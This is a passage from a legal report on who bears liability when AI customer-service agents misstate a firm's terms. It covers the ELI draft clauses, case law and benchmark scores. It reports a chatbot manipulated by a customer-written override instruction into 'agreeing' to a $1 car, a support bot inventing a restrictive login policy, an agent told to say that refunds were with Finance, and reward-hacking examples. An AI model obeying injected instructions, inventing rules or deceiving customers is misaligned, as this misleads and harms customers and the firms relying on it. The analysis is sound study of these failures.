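People also make mistakes when they deal with a firm's software, such as ordering ten cameras instead of one. Article 8 does not cover such slips. In the United States, section 10 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act lets an individual escape the effect of an error made in dealing with a firm's electronic agent, if the agent gave them no chance to prevent or correct it. On discovering the error, the customer must:

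- promptly tell the firm about it and that they did not mean to be bound;
- take reasonable steps to return what they received, or to destroy it if the firm asks;
- not have used it or benefited from it.

The firm's terms cannot take this right away, but the firm can protect itself by having the agent ask "Ten cameras for £4,000, is that right?" before it places an order.

Only individuals have this right, and only for their own errors. The shop therefore cannot use it to undo its agent's statement about 60 days and has to rely on the general law of mistake, which section 10 preserves. Section 10 also lets either party avoid the effect of an error if the two had agreed on a procedure that would have caught it and only that party followed the procedure. For instance, a wholesaler and its regular customers could agree that both sides will confirm any order above £10,000.

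### Three definitions of an unexpected outcome

The European Law Institute, which drafts model laws and contract terms, has dealt with consumers and businesses separately. Its *ELI Guiding Principles and Model Rules on Digital Assistants for Consumer Contracts*, completed in 2025, are broader than the Model Law. They cover the contracts that an assistant makes, how suppliers should design it, the contract under which they supply it, and their liability to third parties. Those rules would matter to the customer whose own agent bought ten cameras overnight if she wanted to sue the agent's supplier.

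For businesses, Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner (2026), in *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions (B2B)*, offer clauses that two companies can put in their contract. The May 2026 text is a working draft that the institute has not approved. It gives the companies three definitions of an unexpected outcome to choose from:

- **Option A:** an action outside the parameters or purposes that the contract sets for the system.
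- **Option B:** an action that the parties could not reasonably have expected, given the nature of the system and its purposes under the contract.
- **Option C:** an action that deviates from the parameters or objectives that the system's user has set in accordance with the contract.

A photography business might buy cameras under a contract that allows returns for 30 days and lets the shop's AI agent confirm the terms but not change them. The agent might then tell the business it has 60 days to return them. The shop's prompt for the agent may give the correct period or still contain an old 60-day promotion.

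| Definition | Text or standard that decides | Prompt gives 30 days | Prompt gives 60 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The contract | Unexpected | Unexpected |
| B | Reasonable expectation | Expected | Expected |
| C | The user's settings | Unexpected | Expected |

The outcome therefore depends on which definition is chosen. Under option A, the official terms prevail both times. Under option B, the shop is bound both times, because 60 days is a believable period and wrong answers about policy are a familiar fault. Under option C, the result depends on operating instructions the business has never seen, which conflicts with the agency law rule that secret limits on an agent's authority do not bind outsiders.

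The draft softens option C by requiring each company to make its settings match the contract and to guarantee that they do. In the last column, the shop has broken that guarantee by leaving the promotion in the prompt. But the guarantee is of little use to a business whose contract does not mention returns. Option B is the fairest default because both sides can judge it from what they know, although it leaves the most to argue about.

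The companies must then choose what happens when an outcome is unexpected. In one version, the company using the system is not bound. In another, it must promptly notify the other side that it rejects the action, or be bound by it. A third version also lets it accept an unexpected outcome it likes. That seems too generous, because a shop could keep its agent's profitable mistakes and reject the costly ones. The duty to give prompt notice at least stops the shop from waiting to see how prices move.

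Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner note that consumer versions of these clauses would have to comply with the law on unfair terms. In Britain, option A would probably be hard to defend under that law, since it would let a shop disown what its agent told a consumer by citing its small print.

### Customers who push the agent

In December 2023, Chris Bakke, a technology executive, opened the chatbot on the website of a Chevrolet dealer in California. He told it to agree with anything the customer said and to end each answer with "and that's a legally binding offer – no takesies backsies". He then asked for a new Tahoe, a large SUV, for $1, and the chatbot agreed, ending its answer with that phrase. He posted screenshots online, and the dealer did not sell him the car.

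Bakke would have had no case, because he knew that the dealer did not mean to sell a Tahoe for a dollar. He also could not claim that the dealer had led him to believe the chatbot had authority, because he had written the sentence about a binding offer himself.

The British shop's 80% discount is less clear-cut. *The Bot Gave Away the Store* relies on a Reddit post from February 2026, and the post's title puts the order at more than £8,000. Haggling is lawful, and a firm that lets its agent negotiate should expect customers to try it. The length of the conversation alone would not have defeated the customer's claim. But the checkout had rejected the discount code before the customer paid the deposit, so they had good reason to doubt that the shop had agreed to anything.

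In June 2026, Zack Giacomelli asked BMW Toronto about selling back his 2021 X3, and its chatbot, Quinn, offered him C$27,162.79. He had not tricked the chatbot into making the offer. According to Canadian Auto Dealer's *It's okay to stub your toe* (2026), the figure was exactly what he still owed on the car, and the dealer said that the chatbot had confused the loan balance with the purchase price. An employee withdrew the offer by telephone, and the dealer then offered C$20,000. It honoured the original figure after the broadcaster CBC got involved. According to Carscoops, Giacomelli told reporters that he had not known he was dealing with AI.

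A price about a third too high is much easier to believe than a car for a dollar. Used cars vary in value, and dealers sometimes overpay for one car to sell another. A suspicious customer might have found the match with the loan balance odd, but it could equally have looked like a convenient way to clear the debt. On those facts, the dealer would have had trouble proving that Giacomelli knew, or should have known, of the mistake.

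UCDA, a Canadian association of used-car dealers, wrote in its newsletter that the customer had asked for more money instead of accepting, which would normally end the original offer. If UCDA is right, no contract existed and the mistake was irrelevant. Carscoops, however, reported that the two sides had agreed. None of these three incidents led to a reported court ruling, so the law on customers who manipulate chatbots still has to come from older cases about people.

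Those cases support a distinction between pressing an agent and deceiving it. A customer who falsely tells the agent that a manager has approved 60 days makes a misrepresentation, so the shop could cancel whatever she obtained by it. A customer who types "ignore your rules about returns" has not lied, but she has shown that she expects the shop's real rules to give a different answer, and the shop will usually have the transcript to prove it.

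The Hamm court left open whether a firm is responsible for answers to slanted questions. Many customers ask such questions innocently, such as "I've got 60 days, haven't I?", and a model inclined to agree with its users may say yes. A competent clerk would correct the customer, so the shop should bear the risk of an agent that does not. The result should change only if the customer knew the true period or kept rephrasing the question until she got the answer she wanted. When a consumer association tests a chatbot, an answer that appears only after elaborate prompting is weak evidence of what ordinary customers will read.

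### Warnings and the duty to check

A general warning that answers may be wrong rarely establishes unilateral mistake, because it does not identify any particular answer as wrong. It matters more to a claim for negligent misrepresentation, which requires reasonable reliance.

The effect of a warning should depend on the agent's answer and the amount at stake. If the agent tells a customer that she has 60 days to return a £400 camera, the warning gives her little reason to doubt it. If the agent tells her that she can return the camera after five years of use, the warning should prompt her to check the returns page.

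The warning is more useful to the firm if customers can easily check the policy, for example through a link to the exact clause beside each answer about returns. The link in *Moffatt* did not protect Air Canada from liability, as the airline had not explained why customers should trust the linked page over the chatbot. A line reading "If this differs from our returns page, the page is correct" would have addressed that problem, and a customer who saw the conflict and ignored it would struggle to show that her reliance was reasonable.

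## When repeated outputs become the firm's policy in fact

The disputes so far have been about what an agent told one customer. The shop's agent answers questions about returns all day, and the shop keeps the transcripts. Suppose a customer's lawyer obtains 10,000 answers about the returns period, and most give 60 days. The lawyer can argue that 60 days is the shop's policy in fact, meaning the rule it follows or announces in practice, even if its official terms differ.

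She could be asking a court to accept any of three things:

1. The answers show what the official terms mean.
2. The answers are terms of her own contract.
3. The answers are the shop's practice, and a regulator or court can hold the shop responsible for it.

These need different evidence. A log that proves a misleading practice to a regulator may still leave her contract at 30 days.

### Patterns between the same two parties

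American sales law already has rules on patterns of conduct. The New York State Senate's *Course of Performance, Course of Dealing, and Usage of Trade* (2014) reproduces section 1-303 of the Uniform Commercial Code, which recognises three kinds:

- A **course of performance** occurs under a single contract that gives a party repeated occasions to perform. The other party knows how it is performing, has a chance to object, and accepts the performance or lets it pass.
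- A **course of dealing** is conduct in earlier transactions between the same parties that gives them a common understanding.
- A **usage of trade** is a practice so regular in a trade or place that people are justified in expecting it.

The camera sale involves one purchase and one return, so it has no course of performance. If the customer had bought four lenses from the shop and returned each on about day 45 for a full refund, she could argue for a course of dealing. The agent's answers to thousands of other people don't help her, because the conduct has to be between her and the shop. The official comment on an earlier version of the rule, in the Hawaii State Legislature's *Comments to Official Text*, describes course of dealing as "restricted, literally" to the parties' own previous conduct. One shop's habits are not a usage of trade either, so to show one she would have to prove that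 camera shops in general give 60 days.

Subscriptions fit the rule better. Suppose a customer gets a box of toilet paper every month, and the terms require her to cancel a delivery at least seven days ahead. For a year, the agent lets her cancel three days ahead. That is a course of performance if the firm knew about it, and a firm is more likely to notice cancelled deliveries than a sentence in a chat, because the cancellations appear in its accounts.

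Even a proven pattern ranks below the written contract. A court must read the express terms and the pattern as consistent whenever that is reasonable. Otherwise, the express terms prevail, followed by course of performance, course of dealing and usage of trade. A clause that says "30 days" can't reasonably be read to mean 60. A pattern could help if the clause were unclear, for example if it didn't say whether the 30 days run from the order or the delivery. English courts are stricter and generally refuse to interpret a contract by what the parties did after making it.

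Section 1-303 qualifies the ranking by allowing a course of performance to show that a party waived or modified a term, subject to the rules on written changes in section 2-209. The toilet paper subscriber may therefore be able to keep cancelling three days ahead until the firm tells her to stop.

### Practices that apply to everyone

The camera customer needs a rule that counts what the shop told other people. The closest examples come from employment and civil rights law.

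Robert Sindermann taught in the Texas state college system for ten years, the last four at Odessa Junior College on one-year contracts. He disagreed publicly with the college's Board of Regents, which declined to renew his contract in 1969 and gave him no hearing. The college wrote in its faculty guide that it had no tenure system. In the next sentence, it told teachers that the administration wanted them to feel they had permanent tenure as long as they taught satisfactorily, cooperated and were happy in their work.

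In *Perry v. Sindermann* (1972), the U.S. Supreme Court held that Sindermann must have a chance to prove that his college had created tenure in practice. The Court thought a university might have an unwritten "common law" of tenure, especially if it had no formal system. Sindermann had to show rules or "mutually explicit understandings" that supported his claim, not just his own hope of keeping the job.

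The justices did not find that Sindermann had tenure, and proving it would have entitled him only to a hearing, not to his job. He would have lost if Texas law gave him no claim to tenure. The constitutional right to a hearing applies only against the government. *Perry* still gives the camera customer an example of a court looking past an official denial to what an institution had led people to understand.

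In *Woolley v. Hoffmann-La Roche, Inc.* (1985), the Supreme Court of New Jersey went further, and against a private company. Richard Woolley, an engineer with no written contract, lost his job in 1978. The company's personnel manual stated a policy of keeping employees who worked efficiently and effectively, and set out steps managers should take before dismissing anyone for poor performance. The company argued that the manual only expressed its philosophy. The court found that the company had almost always followed the manual, but held that the manual itself could bind the company. It said an employer could not offer attractive benefits and "then withdraw them when it chooses".

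The court treated employees' continued work as their side of the bargain and presumed that they had relied on the manual, so an employee did not have to prove they had read it. If the same reasoning applied to the shop, a customer who had never spoken to the agent could claim the 60 days it had promised to others.

But the analogy is weak. Hoffmann-La Roche had carefully prepared a single official text for its whole workforce, while nobody at the shop wrote or approved the agent's answers. Employees also give an employer years of work, whereas most customers only buy a camera. The New Jersey court acknowledged that most courts in other states had refused to enforce such manuals, and it told employers that they could avoid being bound by including a prominent disclaimer.

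A log of conversations looks more like an unwritten policy. The New Jersey Courts' *Exceptions to the Employment-at-Will Doctrine* (2001) is a model instruction telling juries when an unwritten personnel policy binds an employer. An employee must prove four things:

1. The policy or practice contained a promise about the terms of employment.
2. It was pervasive and company-wide.
3. Statements about it were accurate, and the employer had authorised them.
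4. It led employees reasonably to expect that the employer would apply it uniformly and fairly.

The requirement that the statements be accurate matters most for AI agents. Statements alone cannot create a policy, because they must describe a real practice. A clear written disclaimer defeats this claim too.

The U.S. Supreme Court drew a similar line for local governments in *Monell v. New York City Department of Social Services* (1978). Under a federal civil rights statute, a city is liable when its policy or custom violates someone's rights, even if it never formally approved the custom. It is not liable merely because it employs a wrongdoer. The Court quoted an earlier opinion about practices "so permanent and well settled" that they have the force of law. *Monell* concerned an official policy, so these remarks on custom did not decide the case. The Court added in a footnote that the right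 to control an employee is not enough to make a government liable if it exercised no control and did not fail to supervise.

*Monell* is useful for distinguishing a run of individual mistakes from something the organisation itself does. The customer doesn't need it to recover from a private firm for one careless answer.

| Source | What has to recur | Who has to know | What proof brings |
|---|---|---|---|
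| Section 1-303, course of performance | Performance under one contract | The party who could have objected | Help with meaning, or a waiver |
| *Perry* | Rules or understandings that officials fostered | Both sides, since the understanding is mutual | A hearing |
| *Woolley* | One text covering the whole workforce | The employer that circulated it | An enforceable promise |
| *Monell* | A settled custom | Those who set policy, or should have supervised | Liability of the government body |

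Most of these tests share three elements: the conduct is frequent or general, someone responsible knows about it, and that person lets it continue. *Woolley* fits least well, because the company had published the manual on purpose and had nothing to correct.

AI agents make the first and last elements easy to assess. A firm can count its agent's answers in minutes and often correct them with one edit to the prompt. Knowledge is harder to assess because, as with ratification, a stored transcript that nobody has read does not establish it. But the footnote in *Monell* suggests a sensible limit on this requirement. A firm that deploys an agent for a year and never samples its answers has failed to supervise it, and should not be better off than a firm that checked.

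### When one answer is enough

Regulators in the European Union don't need a pattern. In 2010 a Hungarian cable subscriber, Mr Szabó, asked his provider, UPC, when his prepaid period ended so that he could cancel then. UPC told him 10 February 2011, but the correct date was 10 January. He paid two providers for the same weeks, and UPC billed him an extra 5,243 forints. The consumer authority fined UPC 25,000 forints. A Budapest court cancelled the fine, reasoning that one clerical error affecting one customer was not a "practice" and that Szabó could have found the right date elsewhere.

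The European Court of Justice rejected that reasoning in *UPC Magyarorszag* (2015). The EU directive on unfair commercial practices sets no minimum number of incidents or victims. If it did, consumers would have to prove that the firm had misled other people too, which is extremely difficult. It made no difference that UPC had acted honestly or that the correct date was available. The penalty can depend on how often a firm misleads people, whether it means to, and how much harm it does. Lexgo's *ECJ further extends scope of Unfair Commercial Practices Directive* notes that the court's adviser, Advocate General Wahl, had taken the opposite view.

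If the camera shop sold to customers in the EU, a single false answer about its returns period could therefore be a misleading practice. But the directive does not affect contract law, so the ruling would not make the 60-day period a term of any customer's contract.

### Four logs from the camera shop

Suppose the official terms give a 30-day returns period in every case, and the log holds 10,000 answers about that period. The table compares four versions of the log. The third column concerns a customer whom the agent never told about 60 days, since customers who were told have the individual claims described in earlier parts.

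| What the log shows | Does it change the meaning of "30 days"? | Does it give 60 days to a customer who never heard of them? | What practice does it prove? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 answers give 60 days | No | No | None |
| 9,000 do, and managers learned of it three months ago | No | Probably not | Misinforming customers |
| 5,000 do, with no pattern | No | No | Giving unreliable answers |
| 9,000 do, and the shop pays the refunds | No | Arguably | Possibly a 60-day returns period |

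Ten wrong answers in 10,000 are isolated mistakes. They don't form a settled practice, and no manager knew of them. Their timing is still worth checking. If all ten came on the afternoon after someone edited the prompt, the shop should fix the prompt before it produces 9,000 wrong answers.

In the version where managers knew, about 2,250 of the false answers came after they found out, if the answers were spread evenly over a year. Those are the most damaging to the shop, which could have corrected the prompt in an afternoon and can hardly call them honest mistakes. A customer who received one has a much stronger claim for negligence and, if she got it before buying, for reformation.

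But the log doesn't record what happens when people try to return cameras on day 45. If the shop turns them away, its practice is to tell customers they have 60 days but enforce a 30-day limit. By the standard of the New Jersey jury instruction, the answers would then be inaccurate, because the shop has no 60-day policy. The shop would still be exposed to claims from up to 9,000 misled customers and to action by a regulator. Customers who were told 30 days, or who never asked, were not misled.

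Five thousand wrong answers with no pattern are no better proof of a 60-day policy than ten such answers. Half of the shop's customers were told something else, so no customer could reasonably have expected the shop to apply 60 days uniformly. The log does show that the shop was not checking its agent. A court should ask who received which answer before accepting that there is no pattern. If the 60-day answers all went to members of a loyalty scheme, the shop may have two policies, one for members and one for other customers.

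If the shop pays the refunds, its conduct is far better evidence of its policy than its agent's words alone. But if it refunds only customers whom the agent told they had 60 days, its practice is to honour its agent's mistakes, like the chief executive mentioned earlier who honoured misquoted prices. Only customers who were told the wrong period can point to that practice.

If instead the shop refunds anyone who returns a camera within 60 days, 60 days is its policy in fact. But a new customer who had never heard of the practice would struggle to make it part of her contract, because she has no earlier dealings with the shop and the written terms take priority over the practice. *Woolley*'s presumption of reliance would help her, but courts have applied it to employees. She would have a better case if she chose this shop because friends had told her they got refunds on day 50.

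The shop could reply that the late refunds were goodwill. Hoffmann-La Roche made a similar argument about its manual and lost, but its commitments were in writing. The shop can end the practice for future sales by telling customers that it will enforce the 30-day limit. The Supreme Court of New Jersey thought employers could generally change their manuals, but left open whether they could take away job security they had already promised.

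### When the agent is stricter than the terms

An agent can also invent restrictions. In April 2025, users of Cursor, an AI coding assistant, found that switching between devices logged them out. Goldman (2025), in *A customer support AI went rogue*, reports that customer support emails called this "expected behavior" under a new login policy. The emails came from "Sam", an AI agent, and the policy did not exist. According to eWeek, one email described "one device per subscription" as a core security feature.

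A company representative corrected this on Reddit, saying that customers could use Cursor on several machines and that the company was investigating whether a security update had caused the logouts. The correction took three hours, according to CX Today's *A Contact Center Chatbot Invents Company Policies, Now Customers Want Out*, and some users had already announced they were cancelling.

If Cursor had tried to enforce the invented rule, it would probably have failed against customers who had already paid, because a firm normally cannot change a contract by announcing a new term unless the contract allows it. Apparent authority and estoppel wouldn't have helped, because both protect a person who relied on someone else's statement, and Cursor had not relied on anything its customers told it. In the EU, giving consumers false information about their rights can itself be a misleading practice.

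Repetition would not help the firm much either. Section 1-303 applies to both parties, so a subscriber who knowingly accepts worse service for a year may have waived her right to better service. But a subscriber who uses one device because Sam told her she had to doesn't know she is giving anything up. A firm is more likely to succeed if its agent proposes a new bargain that the customer accepts, such as £100 to settle a complaint, as long as the agent has not misled her about her rights.

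Customers can lose money when an agent invents a restriction. A Cursor user who bought a second subscription for her laptop because of Sam's email could claim the price of that subscription on the reliance measure. In the camera example, the agent might tell the customer on day 20 that the returns period was 14 days and has ended. If she gives up and then finds the 30-day clause on day 40, she is £150 worse off. She has much the same estoppel argument as in version B, because the agent again led her to miss a deadline.

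If the agent told customers in 9,000 logged answers that they had 14 days to return goods, this would prove that the shop had misinformed them, but it would not shorten anyone's returns period. A pattern of answers can therefore add to customers' rights much more easily than it can reduce them. This is fair, because only the shop controls its terms and its agent.

### Arguments for treating outputs as policy

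The same control is one reason to treat repeated outputs as policy. Another is that an AI agent is easier to correct than people are. A retailer whose staff quote the wrong returns period has to retrain hundreds of them, and some may forget, but it may be able to correct an AI agent everywhere at once. If the wrong answers continue after someone responsible has noticed them, it is reasonable to infer that the firm accepts them.

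Customers, however, can't see what the agent tells other people, so they can't distinguish a policy from a mistake. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) points out that an invented policy looks like a real one when it comes through a company's own support channel.

Schneier and Sanders (2026) argue in *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* that if companies were excused for faulty AI but not for faulty employees, companies would have a reason to replace their staff with AI even if it made more mistakes. They also object to letting a company honour its statements "when it wants to and disavow them when it doesn't".

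Their essay followed a ruling against Google by a regional court in Munich. Vetrugno, in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, explains that Google's AI summaries had wrongly said a publisher ran subscription scams. The court treated the summaries as Google's own statements because they contained claims found in none of the sources they cited. It also held that Google was liable even though the answers could be checked. Vetrugno sees this and other German rulings, including the one from Hamm, as converging on the view that a company is responsible for what its AI system generates.

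These arguments mostly support holding a firm responsible to each person its agent misleads. Not all of them support making the agent's answer the rule for everyone. The objection to firms choosing between two texts comes closest to supporting that. Suppose the agent tells 9,000 customers that they have 60 days to return a camera, and 400 of them try to do so after day 30. The shop refuses them all at first, then refunds the 40 who send screenshots and threaten to sue. If each of the other 360 lost £150, they would lose £54,000 in total. The shop has used the 60-day answer to attract customers and the 30-day clause to refuse most of the late returns. Individual lawsuits won't stop that, because few people sue over £150. If a regulator could treat the agent's answers as the shop's policy, it could require the shop to repay all 400.

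### Arguments against

A policy is normally something a person chose, but a single answer from a language model may show only what the model happened to produce that time. *The Bot Gave Away the Store* argues that chatbots are not meaningfully different from other representatives just because their errors are probabilistic. That is right for a customer who relied on one answer, since she lost the same amount whatever caused the error, but it is a less convincing reason to call that answer a policy. Random variation is a good explanation for ten wrong answers in 10,000, but it becomes a poor one if 9,000 are wrong.

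People can also create a pattern deliberately. If repeated answers could establish a 60-day policy, members of a bargain-hunting forum might ask the agent many leading questions, and one person with a script could add thousands of conversations overnight. A court should therefore count customers rather than messages, and ignore conversations in which the user suggested the 60 days.

Another objection is that the agent may give different answers to customers in the same position. Two people might buy the same camera on the same day and be told different returns periods. If the shop has to honour each answer, the customer told 60 days gets a better deal by luck. But the shop could remove the inequality by giving everyone 60 days, so the objection can support either side. An ordinary shop also has no general duty to offer equal terms, unlike a railroad with a filed tariff.

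Critics of the recent rulings tend to defend the official terms, not the chatbot. Language Log's *Legally binding hallucinations* quotes Jeremy Telman, a law professor, who blames the result in *Moffatt* on Air Canada's "half-hearted litigation strategy". Telman thinks the airline may have had a "powerful defense" in the tariff it failed to produce. If a valid tariff overrides one wrong answer, it may well override a pattern of 9,000, although a regulator could still act.

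The Budapest court in the UPC case defended firms more directly. It thought that an isolated slip should not count as a practice, especially if the customer could have found the correct information. That is the more natural meaning of "practice" in ordinary language. The European Court of Justice had a good practical answer, which was that it is difficult to prove a firm misled other people. That answer is weaker when the firm's agent logs every conversation and customers or regulators can get the log.

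Finally, firms may respond to liability by withdrawing useful services. Techdirt's *German Court Says Google Is Liable For False Claims* argues that nobody can make AI answers completely accurate, so Google might have to remove its AI summaries in Germany if its appeal fails. Schneier and Sanders accept that some services may close, because the law need not accommodate systems that people can't trust. *The Bot Gave Away the Store* makes a more optimistic prediction, that liability will push firms towards more accurate chatbots and better human review.

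The risk that a firm will withdraw its service is much greater if the service answers questions about everything than if it answers questions about a single shop. Google cannot check in advance every statement its system might make about every publisher, but the camera shop can test whether its agent gives its one returns period correctly. A rule that required the firm to have known of the error and failed to correct it would reduce the risk further. A shop that checked its log and fixed the errors it found would still owe something to the customers it had misled, but would not have to offer the same mistaken terms to everyone else.

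## Writing a behaviour specification in light of these rules

A firm would rather prevent these disputes than win them. Much of the work of prevention goes into the behaviour specification, which sets out how the agent should act and which instructions come first when they conflict. The camera shop's specification has two layers: a general document from the company that trained the model, and the shop's own operating instructions.

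It is easy to confuse the question of whose instructions the agent should follow first with the question of who bears the loss when the agent says something wrong. A shop's instructions take priority over its customer's, but the shop may still have to pay the customer if the agent misinforms her.

### Whose instructions the agent follows

OpenAI calls its general document the Model Spec. OpenAI (2025) gave each instruction one of five levels of authority:

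1. **Root:** fixed rules in the Spec itself, which nobody can override.
2. **System:** rules that OpenAI can vary from product to product.
3. **Developer:** instructions from the firm that builds on the model, here the camera shop.
4. **User:** instructions from the person in the chat, here the customer.
5. **Guideline:** defaults that context alone can displace.

A higher level overrides a lower one, and a later message overrides an earlier one at the same level. Everything else the agent reads, including web pages it looks up and its own earlier messages, is only information unless a higher instruction gives it authority.

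On 29 October 2026 OpenAI reorganised the Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI explains in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that it did so because models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't address. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found the hierarchy "fundamentally unchanged". According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work subject to both.

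The ranking looks quite different from the legal position in the camera dispute.

| Text | Rank as an instruction to the agent | Effect on what the shop owes |
|---|---|---|
| Shop's operating instructions | Developer level, above the customer | Secret limits don't count against the customer |
| Customer's messages | User level | Show what she asked and what she had reason to doubt |
| Returns page the agent looks up | None | Contains the official terms |
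| Agent's earlier answer | None | May hold the shop to 60 days |

The last row causes the most trouble. Suppose the customer returns to the chat on day 45 with a screenshot of the answer she got on day 20. The prompt allows 30 days and the old answer has no authority, so an agent that ranks its instructions correctly will refuse her request. But a court may hold the shop to the old answer through estoppel. The agent obeyed the right instruction, but the shop forgot to tell it how to handle its own past statements.

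Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, gives operators (its word for firms that deploy the model) a similar position. Claude should treat an operator much like a fairly trusted employer and follow an instruction that plausibly has a legitimate business reason, even if the reason is unstated. An operator may restrict what Claude does for users but may not turn Claude against their basic interests. Mowshowitz contrasts the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue with the rules of action in OpenAI's text.

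The two companies' texts differ more on honesty. By default, the 2025 Model Spec prohibited misleading users, either by saying something untrue or by withholding something that would materially change their understanding. A developer could override that default, but only explicitly. In OpenAI's example, a developer tells a bot called Fred to deflect questions about which model it runs on, and the approved reply is that Fred isn't sure. OpenAI added that using its models to mislead people might break its usage policies. Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should basically never lie to anyone. An operator can give it a persona or keep the prompt confidential, but can't have it deceive users in ways that damage their interests.

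The agent in the simulated company from the start of the report was instructed to tell customers that their refund requests were with Finance, although nobody had sent them there. Anthropic's constitution forbids that reply. The 2025 Model Spec gives some support to either answer. The instruction was explicit, which favours following it, but a system-level rule to operate within applicable law outranked any developer instruction, and misleading consumers about refunds is often unlawful.

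Sadon and colleagues found that GPT-6 Astra did much better than Claude Opus 5.5 on six tasks about refunds and orders, although the developers' principles suggest that Claude should do better in such a company. Six tasks are too few to rank the models' honesty in general, but they show that a shop shouldn't choose a model by reading its developer's principles. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI admits its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec.

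Neither text settles what to do when the shop contradicts itself, for example when the prompt contains an old 60-day promotion and the returns page gives 30 days. Under the 2025 Spec, an instruction that the model suspects is mistaken does not apply. In a passage of the 2026 text that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI warns against a model that "privately decides" what someone really wants, and extends the same approach to developers' instructions. The agent should therefore raise the conflict with the shop. But no one from the shop is in the chat, so the agent has to guess unless the shop has given it someone to ask.

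Many of the published examples don't help with cases like this. In one from 2025, a customer tells a car dealer's bot to ignore its instructions and sell a car for $1, and the right answer is to refuse. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples are also too easy, so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. The camera case is difficult because the customer wants to know what the rule is and isn't asking the agent to break one.

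### Why the instructions will have gaps

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) likens giving an AI system an objective to writing a contract. In economics, a "complete contingent contract" would align an agent perfectly with the principal by specifying the agent's reward for every action in every possible state of the world. Nobody can write one; even an agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 omits what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten.

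AI objectives have gaps for much the same reasons. In one case, OpenAI rewarded a system for the points it earned in a boat-racing game, and the system learned to circle the targets without finishing the race. Designers can't think of every contingency, and covering the ones they do think of takes time. Known training methods can't teach some goals, just as some contract terms depend on facts no court could verify. People also leave gaps on purpose, expecting to revise the text or let someone else complete it once they know more. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield concluded that misspecified rewards are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable".

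They were mainly interested in how people manage with incomplete contracts. Law and culture supply implied terms, so a contract for peas doesn't need to specify that they must be fit to eat. They wanted AI researchers to build systems that can draw on the same outside norms. The shop's 30-day rule also depends on such norms, because it doesn't specify whether the days run from the order or the delivery, or whether a customer gets extra time if her camera spent two weeks in the shop's workshop. An experienced clerk would have a fair idea of the answers to both questions.

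The comparison can hold even if an AI agent has no interests of its own and shares whatever goal its designer sets. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield accept that the relationship is cooperative in principle, but the system pursues the goal as stated. Where that differs from the intended goal, designer and system act like parties with opposed interests. If the shop trained its agent on customers' satisfaction ratings, the agent could raise its score by promising 60 days.

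*Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) later applied the argument to language models. It says that a complete contract would need the right reward for every possible input-output pair, and there are far too many outputs to cover. Blycha and colleagues, who are more optimistic about contracts, propose governing AI agents through contracts within existing law, so that good behaviour would not depend on an agent's benevolence or preferences. That could make it clearer who answers for an agent, but these contracts will have gaps like any other.

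Agents may be able to fill the gaps themselves if they have enough other material to work from. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) compares contracts to radio signals with enough redundancy for a listener to rebuild what was lost, and calls AI models "superb receivers" of the contracts that people have written. Its recommendations cover only those contracts. A shop with detailed terms, help pages and records of past decisions may offer similar redundancy, but a ten-line prompt doesn't. One of the AI coding systems described earlier couldn't find a rule in its client's records, so it made one up.

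The model should therefore not invent the norms it uses to fill a gap. *Reading the Room* (2026) is about normative competence in language models, roughly the ability to recognise and apply a community's norms. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) proposes using legal rules as content for AI systems, legal methods to guide their reasoning, and legal concepts as a structure for alignment. It suggests training models on the canons that lawyers use to interpret texts. In British consumer law, if a term could have different meanings, the one most favourable to the consumer prevails. An agent that applied this rule would count the 30 days from delivery if the terms did not specify a start date.

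Riedl and Desai would add loyalty and disclosure to the honesty and harmlessness that developers already aim for in e-commerce agents. Loyalty raises an awkward question for a shop's agent, which works for the seller when it deals with a customer. Disclosure is more useful to the customer than loyalty.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield open their paper with a remark by the contract scholar Ian Macneil that "a promise made and a promise heard are two different things". The shop's instructions govern the promise made, but in most of the disputes in this report the court looks mainly at what the customer heard.

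### How often agents depart from a written policy

Gaps are only part of the problem, because agents also break clear rules. In 2024 Yao, Shinn and colleagues released τ-bench, an early test of this. A language model plays a customer of a shop or an airline, and the agent gets a policy document and tools for reading and changing the company's database. The grader checks whether the database ends in the correct state and whether the agent gave the customer any information the task required. GPT-4o, then a leading model, completed fewer than half the tasks.

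A 2025 successor, τ²-bench, added a telecoms company whose customers must do some of the work themselves, such as changing settings on their phones. By August, OpenAI's GPT-5 completed about 97% of the telecoms tasks and 81% of the retail ones. Harder tests have since replaced these. On the two described at the start of the report, *$\tau^\tau$-Bench* and the benchmark by Sadon and colleagues, strong agents still went wrong about a fifth of the time.

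The original τ-bench grades mostly what an agent does, so these figures don't directly measure how often agents make false statements to customers. An agent could tell a customer that she had 60 days to return an item, correctly refuse her return on day 45, and leave the database as it should be. It would pass unless the returns period was among the required information. A shop that wants to know what its agent tells customers has to grade the agent's statements as well.

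An average score also hides how consistent an agent is. τ-bench introduced a measure called pass^k, which estimates the chance that an agent completes a task in all of k attempts. If the agent succeeds in c of n trials of a task, its score on that task is

C(c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k trials from n. The benchmark score is the mean over all tasks. GPT-4o's pass^8 on the retail tasks was below 25%. The older measure pass@k counts a task as solved if any one of k attempts succeeds. That makes sense for a programmer who can discard failed attempts, but a customer usually gets only one answer.

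Two agents with the same average can have very different values of pass^k. Suppose each tries two tasks eight times.

| Agent | Successes on task 1 | Successes on task 2 | Average | pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 6 of 8 | 6 of 8 | 75% | 21% |
| Y | 8 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 75% | 51% |

Agent Y is easier to manage. The shop can let it handle the first task and send the second to a person, whereas agent X may fail at either.

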